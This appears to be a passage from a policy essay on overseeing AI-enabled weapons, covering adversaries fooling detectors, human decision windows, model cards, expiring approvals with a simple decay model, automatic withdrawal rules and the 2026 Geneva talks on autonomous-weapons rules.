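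West and colleagues also describe U.S. Marines who got past an AI surveillance system in an exercise by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. They argue that retraining the system would have kept the Marines from repeating that success on later days. That is plausible for the cardboard boxes, but the Marines might soon have found another disguise, much as new adversaries kept beating the retrained KataGo.

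In the Australian paper, West and colleagues warn that improvised updates may skip quality checks, and that units working with different programmers can end up with incompatible software. They therefore favor changes within authorized limits. They acknowledge that legal rules may slow adaptation in some operations, particularly those with allies. But they call systems that take weeks to validate "unfit" for this kind of adaptation, which could pressure a unit to put the deadline ahead of testing.

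A 72-hour process is most defensible when mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, as with an interceptor that an operator supervises. If a weapon without a video link searches for targets among civilians, the unit may not learn of a mistake until long after the attack.

### More time for human judgment

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Part of the evidence comes from a study of drivers in automated cars. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and the rule would exempt defensive systems that must act without any delay.

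The proposal's main strength is that it doesn't depend on knowing how the enemy will adapt. A person may recognize a tractor that a newly retrained detector has marked as a tank, even if no tester thought to check for tractors. The rule would also make human approval the default and require a justification for any use of full autonomy.

The group calls five seconds a minimum, but it often won't be enough, since some of the West Point cadets followed wrong advice even after a longer look at the aircraft. A decision window also can't help with targets the software never detects. The interceptors used against jet-powered Shaheds would probably be exempt, so the rule would mainly affect weapons that attack ground targets, where hitting the wrong target is a greater danger.

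The same group wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would have a model card, a standard document listing its tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. To show why training data matters, the group cites Maven, whose image recognition was trained mainly on footage of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until it had satellite images from there. Users could have learned of this limit from a model card. But a card written before the contract describes the first version of the model, so developers would need to revise it with every retraining.

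### Approvals that expire

An approval that expires would correct the imbalance in the American rules, because the military would have to reexamine a weapon even if its software hadn't changed. A yearly review of the directive doesn't do this, since it updates the policy rather than the approval of a particular model.

The right length depends on how often the enemy changes. Suppose important changes come at random, on average once every $m$ weeks, and each renewal brings the model fully up to date. If approvals last $T$ weeks, the average share of that time during which the model is out of date is

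$$1-\frac{m}{T}\left(1-e^{-T/m}\right).$$

With a change every eight weeks on average, the results are:

| Length of approval | Chance of a change before it expires | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12% | 6% |
| 4 weeks | 39% | 21% |
| 13 weeks | 80% | 51% |
| 52 weeks | more than 99% | 85% |

An annual approval would offer little protection in a war like the one in Ukraine, where some countermeasures appear within weeks. Weekly renewals would keep the model current but could overwhelm the reviewers, who might start approving everything. If models decay as unevenly as the malware detectors did, an expiry date is more useful as a fallback that makes someone check recent results than as a prediction of when the model will fail.

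The expiry of an approval shouldn't leave troops defenseless during an attack. It could end permission for the autonomous mode only, and an operator would then have to approve each target until the approval is renewed. This is practical for weapons that already have both modes and a working link to the operator.

### Automatic withdrawal

A withdrawal rule would take a system out of service when its measured performance fell too low, rather than on a set date. The American directive already requires that people be able to deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, but it doesn't specify how bad the results must be before they have to do so. Setting that level in advance would make it harder for a commander under pressure to explain away a decline.

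When software misses targets, the decision to withdraw it should depend on how it compares with the best available alternative, not on a fixed minimum success rate. In the hypothetical comparison of interceptors, software stopped 30% of jets and pilots flying by hand stopped 25%, so a rule that withdrew any software below 50% would replace it with something worse. Mistaken attacks on civilians or friendly forces need a separate and much stricter trigger, because success against other targets doesn't make up for them.

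The trigger also works only if someone pools enough results from many operators. An enemy who learned the rule might try to trigger a withdrawal, for example by accepting losses to produce a run of failures just before a major attack. Commanders should therefore be able to override a withdrawal based on misses, with a recorded reason and a short deadline for review.

Under the 2026 memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A manufacturer could therefore recommend withdrawing the software and supply the evidence, but the government would have to control the shutdown.

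### Binding limits and the Geneva decision

Supporters of binding limits doubt that better reviews are enough. Human Rights Watch says the Pentagon's directive does not adequately address the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organizations want these weapons regulated or banned. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

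Such limits have an advantage when tactics change quickly. A ban on autonomous attacks against people applies to every version of the software, so nobody has to decide whether the latest retraining was substantial. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets also reduce the harm it can do if its model is outdated. The American directive already requires weapons to stay within the time and area that commanders intend, but a commander can choose a large area.

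A ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply to learned software, because a detector may be predictable against the enemy's current equipment and unpredictable a month later. Negotiators would have to decide whether a weapon that was lawful when a state approved it becomes unlawful when its performance falls. Limits on autonomous weapons would also not cover many semi-autonomous weapons, including most of the Ukrainian drones whose learned software is publicly known.

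On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

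Dozens of update cycles like those seen in Ukraine could fit into two years, so a list of approved countermeasures or software would be obsolete before the experts finished their work. The experts could instead require states to retest a weapon when the enemy changes, even if the weapon's software stays the same. A nonbinding text could include the same duty, but states could ignore it during a war, when retesting is most inconvenient.
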